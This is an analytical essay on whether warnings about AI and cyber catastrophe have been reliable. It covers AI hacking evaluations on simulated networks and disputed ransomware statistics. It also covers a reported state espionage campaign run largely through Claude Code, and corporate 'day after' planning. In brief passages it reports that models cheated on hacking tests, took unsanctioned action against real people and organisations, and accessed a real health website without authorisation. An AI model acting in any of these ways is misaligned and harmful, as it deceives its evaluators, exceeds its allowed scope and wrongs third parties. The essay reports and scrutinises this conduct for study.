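Even if ten comparable warnings had all failed, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a short record, would give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of being right, or about 8%. It would take 98 failures to bring that down to 1%. If a response costs a hundredth of the loss it prevents, a warning is worth giving once its chance of being right reaches 1%, so ten failures would not justify ignoring the next one. A sceptic can fairly object that the rule starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, which is far too generous to predictions of extinction. But then most of the sceptic's confidence comes from already thinking extinction very unlikely, and the failed warnings add little to it.

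The third premise is weaker still. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists checked and explained why it wouldn't. With AI, many of the people who know the technology best are raising the alarm, and the rest of the field has offered no comparable reassurance. But expertise doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Clark helped to run the laboratory that built GPT-2 and still misjudged when people would misuse it and how badly. He concluded that AI researchers have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms, and that this is a serious problem when they use those forecasts to justify laws.

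A specific argument about AI has to be answered on its merits. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk. One comparison was between Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligent system. The two agreed about what AI could do at the time but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun also appealed to history, but he argued that it would repeat itself because every technical breakthrough has led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy replied in effect that this works in cybersecurity because people can recover from their mistakes, which they could not do after extinction. Ukraine's engineers restored power within hours,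 which is good evidence for LeCun as long as failures stay recoverable, but a list of past panics doesn't show whether they will.

Whether one group's failures count against another depends on what the groups share. Richard Clarke's claims about exploding refineries are almost no evidence about Hinton's judgement. The 2019 GPT-2 announcement is more relevant to Anthropic's warnings today, because three of the people who signed it, Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, later helped found the company. A listener has good reason to discount the dates they predict somewhat. All these groups are also tempted to make frightening claims, because those get more attention than dull ones.

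Defenders of the AI warnings reply that hardly any dated prediction of an AI catastrophe has failed. One of them asked on Twitter in late 2024 for examples and received none that was both specific and wrong, although fewer than 10,000 people saw the request. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass humans in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can show he was wrong before 2043. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, came closer to naming a date. Techdirt quotes him as saying, "I'm not even sure we'll get out of this decade!"

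The obvious reply is that a prediction without a date can't fail, so a lack of failures doesn't show that the warnings are reliable. Both sides are right, so the extinction warnings have no track record, good or bad.

Weiss-Blatt tries to get around this by treating proposed regulations as predictions. The Center for AI Safety, she writes, wanted to ban the open release of models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, a level already passed by Meta's Llama 2, which anyone has been able to download since July 2023. She quotes the investor Rohit Krishnan on such limits: "It's always just a bit higher than where we are today". Whoever proposes a limit has to judge where the danger is great enough to justify it, but isn't predicting that exceeding it will end the world. Llama 2 has caused no catastrophe, so that limit was probably too low.

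### How AI warnings differ from cyber warnings

| | Cyber-doom warnings | AI warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Governments classified much of the evidence | Companies keep some models and tests private, but outsiders can test what they release |
| Financial interest | Contractors sold protection against the danger | Developers sell the technology they warn about, and campaigners depend on donors |
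| Measurability | Few serious attacks to study | Frequent tests of capability, but none of extinction |
| Rate of change | Power grids change over decades | Models change within months |

Secrecy has become more of a problem since 2019. Building a copy of GPT-2 cost about $50,000, so sceptics could check OpenAI's claims for themselves. Hardly anyone outside the largest companies can now afford to copy a leading model. When a company withholds one, the public has to rely on the company and the few organisations it gives access to for evidence about what the model can do.

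The financial motives are also more complicated. A company that calls its product dangerous may be advertising how powerful it is. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, thinks the claim is "a great way to build buzz", though he believed it when Anthropic made it. The company may also be inviting regulations that will cost it money, a risk that contractors selling firewalls never ran. Weiss-Blatt says that donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, have put $1.6 billion into groups concerned with extinction. The critics have backers too. The Center for Data Innovation, for example, belongs to a think tank that takes money from technology companies.

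AI warnings are easier to test than warnings about cyberattacks. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it writes convincing propaganda, and repeat the test on the next model, whereas nobody could test whether a cyberattack would bring down American society. But it is hard to estimate harm from such a test. Goldstein and Sastry write in *The PPOu Framework* that it is often unclear whether people who worry about malicious use have misjudged how likely or how severe it would be.

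AI changes so fast that old false alarms are a poor guide to new warnings. Clark estimated that by 2024 a model like GPT-2 could be trained for about $250. A warning that was wrong about one model may be right about another a few years later, even if the same people give it in nearly the same words. In 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking, and later released a version with safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of playing the media "like a fiddle" and reminded readers of GPT-2. Marcus had signed the 2023 pause letter, so he doesn't dismiss every AI danger. But Anthropic could point to thousands of software flaws that its model had found, whereas OpenAI had a few samples of fluent text to show in 2019.

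## AI and cyberattacks: claims checked against evidence, 2025 and 2026

Outsiders could check Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview better than they could check most earlier claims about AI and hacking, several of which had failed scrutiny during the previous year. The table sorts the main claims of 2025 and 2026 by whether they concerned AI's capability, attackers' use of it or the resulting harm.

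| Date | Claim | Kind | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks | Use | Security practitioners, who rejected it |
| August 2025 | Somebody had made the first AI-powered ransomware | Use | The university researchers who had made it |
| November 2025 | Chinese state hackers had Claude do most of the work in a spying campaign | Use and harm | Nobody outside Anthropic, at least in public |
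| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview could attack networks by itself | Capability | The UK AI Security Institute |
| October 2026 | A hacker used AI to steal South Korean bank customers' data | Use and harm | The security company CrowdStrike |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra had "Critical" hacking ability | Capability | The UK AI Security Institute |

### How eight gangs became 80% of attacks

The ransomware figure came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security. The researchers counted 2,811 ransomware incidents in 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". In their executive summary, they turned this into a different claim, that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

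The 2,272 incidents are exactly the total for eight gangs, led by LockBit with 815 and RansomHub with 548, because the researchers counted every attack by those gangs as an AI attack. A gang that had once asked a chatbot to edit an e-mail could count as AI-enabled, and so could all its attacks. Removing LockBit alone would lower the share of incidents counted as AI attacks to 52%.

The paper sometimes relied on thin evidence to put a gang on its list. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, it cited a web page whose title described the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". That was a prediction about 2025, but the attacks took place in 2024. The paper also described the worms WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, though both date from 2017 and spread by following ordinary programmed instructions.

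Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk. The university's name made the number more believable, as Purdue's had done for McAfee's trillion-dollar figure. Sivesind (2025) wrote in a trade publication article, *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that AI had powered the attacks.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to break-ins professionally, publicly attacked the MIT Sloan paper that autumn. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as writing that companies in his line of work all see the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the spread of WannaCry, laughed at the method. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according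 to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

Beaumont was right about the paper, but he also wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", which his evidence couldn't establish. Investigators can usually work out how an intruder got in, but seldom whether the intruder had a chatbot's help beforehand, so nobody knows what share of ransomware attacks involved AI.

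### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware" and named it PromptLock. The program used a freely available language model to write parts of its own code as it ran. Two days later ESET learned that the software came from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The doctoral student Md Raz and his colleagues had built it to test whether a language model could run a whole attack.

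Academic researchers had uploaded the PromptLock prototype to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, without clearly marking it as academic work. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that it didn't work outside the laboratory and that ESET took it for the work of criminals. ESET's announcement (2025) was more careful than that account suggests. It called PromptLock a proof of concept, though the same sentence called the threat "very real". As with GPT-2, the headline omitted the qualification.

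The PromptLock prototype was some evidence that AI could power ransomware, but no evidence that criminals were using it that way. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude for large-scale theft and extortion of personal data, and SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* pointed out that criminals were already using AI in such attacks. The general claim that criminals were using AI in attacks was therefore right, even though PromptLock, its most famous example, was not a real attack.

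### Anthropic's espionage report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The company was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. It said Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only four to six important decisions in each campaign.

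Anthropic announced that the AI had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the campaign. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". If "multiple" means ten or fewer, the first version overstated the speed at least a hundredfold. The mistake didn't affect the main claim, but it exaggerated the detail that made the attack sound least human, and many news outlets had published their reports before the correction.

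Defenders complained more that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the computers the attackers used. Security companies that report an attack usually publish these so that other organisations can search their own networks. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. In 2024 the American agencies that exposed Volt Typhoon had given utilities much more usable information.

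Anthropic had a partial excuse, because by its account the hackers relied mostly on common, freely available tools, which leave few distinctive traces. It also reported that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as stolen secrets, so the hackers had to check its work. A company that only wanted to advertise its model's power would probably have left that out.

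The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret even if it is accurate, because it measures the share of the work done by AI, and people may have done the part that mattered most. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell, because only the company has published an account based on the records. Tests in 2026 made that account more believable, much as Volt Typhoon did for the 2009 grid story, but they aren't evidence of what happened in 2025.

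### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, so few people could examine it. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access, but the agency that protects American civilian networks did not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, also had access and published its results.

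AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of separate hacking puzzles. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The second used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The range, called The Last Ones, required 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

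The range had planted weaknesses and nobody defending it, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulated an industrial site. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

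Both limits soon looked temporary. A later version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Within about a month of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that models increasingly gain such skills as a by-product of getting better at programming and working independently. If so, a company that withholds its model can probably delay the spread of a capability only briefly. Two graduate students who replicated GPT-2 in 2019 concluded the same about withholding that model.

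AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, in hours of a human expert's time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models had exceeded the earlier projections. The revised estimate raises the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to nearly sixfold.

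These scores can be too high as well as too low. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A model that passes by cheating may lack the skill the test was meant to measure. AISI publishes such problems alongside its alarming results, which is a reason to trust it more, even though an institute that studies AI risk benefits when people take that risk seriously.

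### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range simulated the network of a company doing sensitive research, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range was meant to test whether a model could find its own route through a network where nobody had planted one.

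OpenAI's two newest large models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber test the first time the institute tried them on it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
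| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is unlikely to be luck. A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed in all 12 only about one time in 20. But every run was on the same network, so the results show that the model was reliable there. They don't show how many other networks it could break into.

For the test, AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and kept a more permissive version for approved security specialists. The test therefore shows what someone could do with the model if its safeguards failed, or with an equally capable model that had none.

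Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes two more conditions of the test. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether the models would avoid detection or keep their access once somebody noticed them. AISI also set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no login details, but they started in a position closer to that of an intruder who already had a foothold. AISI plans to test breaking in and moving around inside the network separately next time.

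Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the range had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways to break in but also less to search. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test may be able to do more than the test required.

Some of the coverage was less careful. Constantin's headline gives the time of the fastest run, which is about a third of the median given later in the article. Other reports contrasted the five hours with the five months people took to build the range, but building a network and breaking into it are different jobs. A team of human experts attacking Zero Energy would have been a useful comparison.

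OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own safety rules. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. AISI believes its result supports the second criterion. The rating measures capability, so a model can receive it even if no one has used it in an attack.

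Outsiders can't repeat the test in AISI's published technical report because they have neither the range nor a version of the models without safeguards. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* offers a partial check through a second set of tests, on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult group. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the hard ones can't have been much harder for them, but GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at every level except the highest.

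### Which doubts of 2025 no longer hold

In autumn 2025 several experts told Transformer, for its article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that AI hacking was still quite limited. Bruce Schneier, who had dismissed the 2009 grid story, asked whether anyone could tell an AI to break into a network and have it do so. He said the results of early experiments were "not zero, but they're not great". His summary was reasonable at the time, and he correctly predicted that AI would get better at this. Little more than a year later, two models had broken into a network as instructed in every completed run.

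Juraj Jánošík, ESET's head of AI, said that a model able to work without a person giving it a purpose was far off. The OpenAI models needed no help with the attack, but AISI did give them the goal, so his claim still holds if read literally. He and many others probably expected people to do much more than set the goal.

John Halstead, one of the researchers behind the $500 billion estimate of cybercrime's cost, made two arguments. The first was that breaking into something like a power grid or a nuclear site required great skill, and that an AI able to break into the most secure systems would be close to matching people at most tasks. Results on the simulated networks Cooling Tower and Zero Energy weaken this argument, though neither is a real plant with operators on duty. His second argument was that even the worst cyberattacks had done limited damage relative to the world economy, with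 NotPetya at about $10 billion. Tests on simulated networks can't overturn this argument because they don't measure the harm that attacks cause.

The new capability is likely to spread. AISI found in 2026 that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, a downloadable model would match it between about March and June 2027. Users can often remove the safeguards from such a model, so a test with safeguards off would then be closer to real conditions. AISI cautions that it can't predict from this measurement whether downloadable models will reproduce the most recent jumps.

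### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

A large increase in danger from AI might appear first in the number of known software flaws. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

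If the share of flaws exploited held steady at 1.4%, the number exploited roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to 1,400 of the 100,000 recorded in 2026. The number of attacks may not have doubled, because a gang can replace one flaw with another and break into the same number of companies. Attackers have had only a few weeks to exploit the flaws recorded in the autumn, so the 2026 figure may still rise.

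Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed. A fix also suggests that the maintainers agreed the flaw was real. The other reports may be just as sound, but volunteers maintain much of the world's software and can't deal with thousands of reports at once. Until more of the flaws are fixed, the number found is a much better measure of what the model can do than of any improvement in security.

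### A marked rise or marketing nonsense?

Officials expected attacks to rise too. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform hacking and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

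Officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation at the start of November, when the NCSC published its annual review. Three weeks later the agency described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Both statements can be true if criminals had started using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving AI-driven tools that security testers had originally developed. But "a marked rise" doesn't specify how large the increase was.

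Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, had given a very different account at a conference in Dublin on 11 November. She called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Coker (2026) reports her examples in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*. Proofpoint often finds AI-written malicious programs that don't work. One gang's fraudulent e-mails got worse after it adopted AI, and some had no text at all.

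Larson's evidence has an advantage over laboratory tests because it comes from real campaigns. But careless attackers are easier to catch, so a security company will see more of their mistakes than of careful attackers' successes. Proofpoint is best known for e-mail security, and AI may help attackers more with tasks other than fraudulent e-mail. Her argument doesn't conflict with AISI's test, because most criminals don't have GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, and a capable model can still produce poor work for an operator who doesn't check it.

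Larson and the NCSC agreed on more than their headlines suggest. The agency found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that their AI tools were noisy and easy to detect. It thought good basic security could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Larson also accepted that AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. They disagreed mainly about how much this matters. It may matter little to a company that updates its software promptly, but a company that has left an old flaw unpatched for years can no longer rely on attackers failing to notice it.

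Some of the NCSC's forecasts are easier to test than others. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). It is hard to say what would prove him wrong. The agency also judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence assessments normally use that phrase for a probability of 80% to 90%, so this forecast can be scored if investigators can establish whether an attack used AI.

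After AISI's December result, Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one small simulated network. But even a modest increase in risk justifies a warning, because the agency mostly asks organisations to take easy precautions that were worth taking anyway, such as installing updates.

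### Intrusions into real systems

Some of the clearest evidence that AI could get into real systems came from the companies and institutes testing it. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly using basic methods. AISI also published a report on one of its own routine tests, in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

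OpenAI also gained unauthorised access to an Australian health website. Access to a real website is stronger evidence than success on a cyber range, because nobody built the site for an AI to attack. It also wrongs the owner, who never agreed to take part. But access alone doesn't establish that anyone's medical information was stolen or that a patient's care suffered.

Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools, including ones based on the Chinese model DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea. The campaign reportedly included breaches at two banks. The security company CrowdStrike found that the hacker had also asked Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data.

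This claim covers both the use of AI and the resulting harm. It rests on an investigation by a named company, CrowdStrike, which is stronger evidence than a leak from unnamed officials. But CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so confirmation from the banks themselves would strengthen the claim. It is also unclear how much of the damage was due to AI, because thieves stole bank customers' data long before chatbots existed, and this hacker might have been able to do it without them.

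## The cyber-doom script in AI politics, autumn 2026

On 27 August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter warning that hospitals, technology firms and other organisations had a "limited window" to strengthen their defences against AI-powered cyberattacks. The letter had more than 100 signatories, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

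The phrase suggests a deadline without giving one, so nobody can say when the window has closed. But readers could check part of the warning, because the UK AI Security Institute had already published tests in which AI models took over simulated company networks. The signatories were also warning of a threat that organisations could prepare for.

Like the contractors who warned of cyberwar, AI developers increasingly sell protection against the danger. Curi reports that most security professionals think the only answer to the dangerous models anyone can already download is to use AI against them. If they are right, the companies that signed the letter will earn money from the remedy as well.

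### Ten per cent within a decade

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk.

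Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not unreasonable", as Lee (2026) recounts in *Secure What Is Already Here*. On 16 September Hinton briefed senators at Bernie Sanders's invitation, then told reporters that Congress had perhaps a year.

These estimates improved on the two open letters of 2023, which gave neither a probability nor a date, but they are still almost impossible to test. Suppose a listener thinks the true risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Ten safe years would be 90% likely in the first case and 99% likely in the second, so afterward the listener should still give Hinton's 10% figure a 48% chance of having been right. Hinton's remark about Congress gave a deadline for action, but a headline could turn it into a prediction of disaster within a year, even though a 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is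 only about 1% a year.

Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss as advertising than a company's, because Coxon was leaving the company and criticising it. The resignation is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but Coxon could still be wrong about the probabilities.

Lee, a security specialist, proposed a different test of belief, asking who was cashing out their retirement savings. If nobody was, he argued, people "believe in a better future than we admit". The test doesn't work for a risk of 10%, because someone who accepts Hinton's figure still has a 90% chance of needing the money. A 65-year-old American has more than a 10% chance of dying within ten years from ordinary causes, and very few empty their retirement accounts because of it.

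Lee also made a stronger complaint, pointing out that nobody from cybersecurity, digital forensics or incident response was in the room with the senators, although these are the people who investigate what an attacker did. He wanted the doom scenarios investigated and more attention given to securing existing systems.

### Planning for a revolt

On 9 October Axios published Curi's report on how AI companies were preparing for "the day after" a catastrophe. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that would cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. Their planning was mostly about politics, whereas RAND's players in 1995 had practised running a government during the attack. The executives thought the public would turn on them and that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut AI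 down. Much of the work was an effort to educate Congress before that happened.

OpenAI confirmed that it held preparedness exercises but said its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Curi also reported that many leading AI researchers and executives considered a major incident inevitable, and that many industry insiders expected one within six to 12 months. A company can prepare for an incident without expecting one, so the exercises are no evidence for the forecast.

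The forecast predicts a major event by October 2027, whereas most cyber-doom scenarios had no date. But the insiders are anonymous, and Curi doesn't say how many there were or what would count as "major". They may know about models the public hasn't seen. They also work together and read the same internal reports, so agreement among many of them may be little better evidence than one person's opinion.

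They also gave no probability, so it is hard to know how much to blame them if nothing happens. In the earlier Bayesian example, a quiet year should lower the listener's trust from 80% to 29% if they meant that an event was 90% likely, but only to about 62% if they meant 60%.

### Lawson recognises the plot

Sean Lawson, the communication scholar who studied reactions to *American Blackout*, thought he had seen this before. In *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), published on 14 October, he describes a script that American debates about cybersecurity have followed for thirty years. Speakers treat catastrophe as inevitable and assume that the public will panic. They predict that the government will act only after the disaster, unless the imagined one frightens officials into acting sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of a threat because serious people are worried about it.

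Lawson traces the phrase "the day after" to a television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched in 1983. RAND borrowed the title for its planning method. Lawson calls such exercises a kind of fiction, "official" when a government writes it and "nonofficial" when a company does. Some companies publish research partly to market themselves, and he thinks the AI companies' scenarios serve a similar purpose but are aimed at Congress.

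He concedes that planning for an uncertain future is important and that political scientists have been making wargames more systematic. His charge that speakers treat catastrophe as inevitable fits the insiders in Curi's report, but OpenAI explicitly denied that its exercises do this.

The 1983 film is an awkward example for Lawson. He notes that President Ronald Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it helped to change his views on nuclear war. Although the film was fiction meant to frighten people, nuclear weapons were real, and Reagan had good reason to think about them.

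Lawson also argues that people who tell disaster stories want policies that benefit themselves. Curi's report gives him some support, since the executives knew that Congress wouldn't pass regulation yet but wanted to influence the laws it would consider after a catastrophe. Frightening Congress is risky for them, though, because it might adopt Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or the pause in advanced AI development that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted. Some companies accepted a milder proposal for a compulsory "kill switch" on advanced AI, so the best evidence of self-interest would be lobbying that used the danger to promote such rules and defeat the stricter ones.

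The philosopher Fabio Vighi takes the suspicion further in *Preparedness* (2026), suggesting that talk of resilience may protect the economic system that created the risk. He quotes Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, who said that Britain might be heading for something "potentially as dramatic as Covid". Lawrence's comparison needs justification, because Covid killed millions of people and cyberattacks are known to have contributed to very few deaths. But vulnerable computers need repairing regardless of who profits.

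### An argument about September 2001

A month earlier, *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) had criticised people who used the 25th anniversary of the 11 September 2001 attacks to warn about AI. In one of its examples, the House Intelligence Committee quoted Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who compared the challenge of AI to the "failure of imagination" before the attacks. In another, Philip Bobbitt, a former White House official, wrote in the *New York Times* that AI had made two new kinds of attack predictable: a cyberattack on infrastructure and the release of a deadly pathogen.

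Lawson replies that officials in the late 1990s had imagined too much. Their worries about terrorists with computers or biological weapons distracted them from more ordinary threats. He worked on a database of such cases in 1999. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, failed when it tried to use biological weapons because they were so hard to make and spread.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, officials can worry about several dangers at once, and the investigation of the attacks found more specific failures, such as the CIA's delay in telling the FBI that two known al-Qaeda members had entered the country. Second, biological terrorism was a real danger. Within weeks of the attacks, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died.

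Aum's failure is evidence that amateurs found biological weapons difficult in the 1990s. Bobbitt claims that AI will make them easier. Anyone assessing that claim needs to know how much a model helps a beginner, which the cult's record can't show.

### The French refrigerators

Two days after Curi's report appeared, hackers remotely switched on the defrost function in the refrigeration systems of hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, cites reports of about 300 affected Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 belonging to Coopérative U. The Paris prosecutor later counted around 700 victims.

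A second wave on the night of 1 November affected more than 50 shops in Belgium and smaller numbers in several other countries, according to Martin's *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (2026). Retailers said somebody had set their freezers to 50°C, and a Swedish manager described hot air blowing into them. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) reports that the French authorities also found that somebody had tampered with cold storage at three sites of the national blood service.

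These attacks physically damaged part of Europe's food supply, but they were much smaller than the disasters in cyber-doom scenarios, and they didn't need AI. Many of the controllers were connected to the internet but had been discontinued and no longer received security updates. Danfoss, one of the manufacturers, had told customers in October 2025 that attackers had already used its controllers against 40 stores in Israel, and against Russian supermarkets at the start of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

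Nobody has shown what part AI played, if any. Katrien Eggers of Belgium's cybersecurity agency said after the second wave that the agency didn't know whether the attackers had used it. On 30 October, Security Buzz's *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed* (2026) reported that AI could find weaknesses in such equipment very quickly, but that doesn't show how these hackers got in.

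DomainTools Investigations reports that France has blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the October attack. Three days after the attack, Lawson wrote that cyberattacks were so far the least effective of Iran's responses in its war with the United States. That may still be true, since spoiled food is minor compared with the damage missiles can do. But if France is right, Iran had just done more with cyberattacks than Lawson could have known.

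### Lawson's five tactics

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had accused Anthropic of exploiting the media, mentioned the French attack in *Breaking news* (Marcus, 2026), a post on 22 October. The post began with an Axios report that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were getting into accounts at American banks. Marcus listed other attacks and argued that governments should not regulate only the most advanced models, because existing ones were already causing serious problems. A day later, *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) used the post as a case study and also criticised an Associated Press story about the refrigerators.

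| Tactic | What the speaker does | Lawson's example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflation | Treats several different threats as one big one | Marcus discusses cyberattacks, deepfakes and harm to education together |
| Strategic ambiguity | Uses vague words and lets the audience fill in the rest | "Mayhem", and attacks that "may have been facilitated by agents" |
| Appropriation | Uses fear of one event to warn about a different danger | The Associated Press story moves from the refrigerators to future AI attacks |
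| Turning fact into fiction | Gives a real event a cause for which there is no evidence | Marcus links AI agents to the refrigerators |
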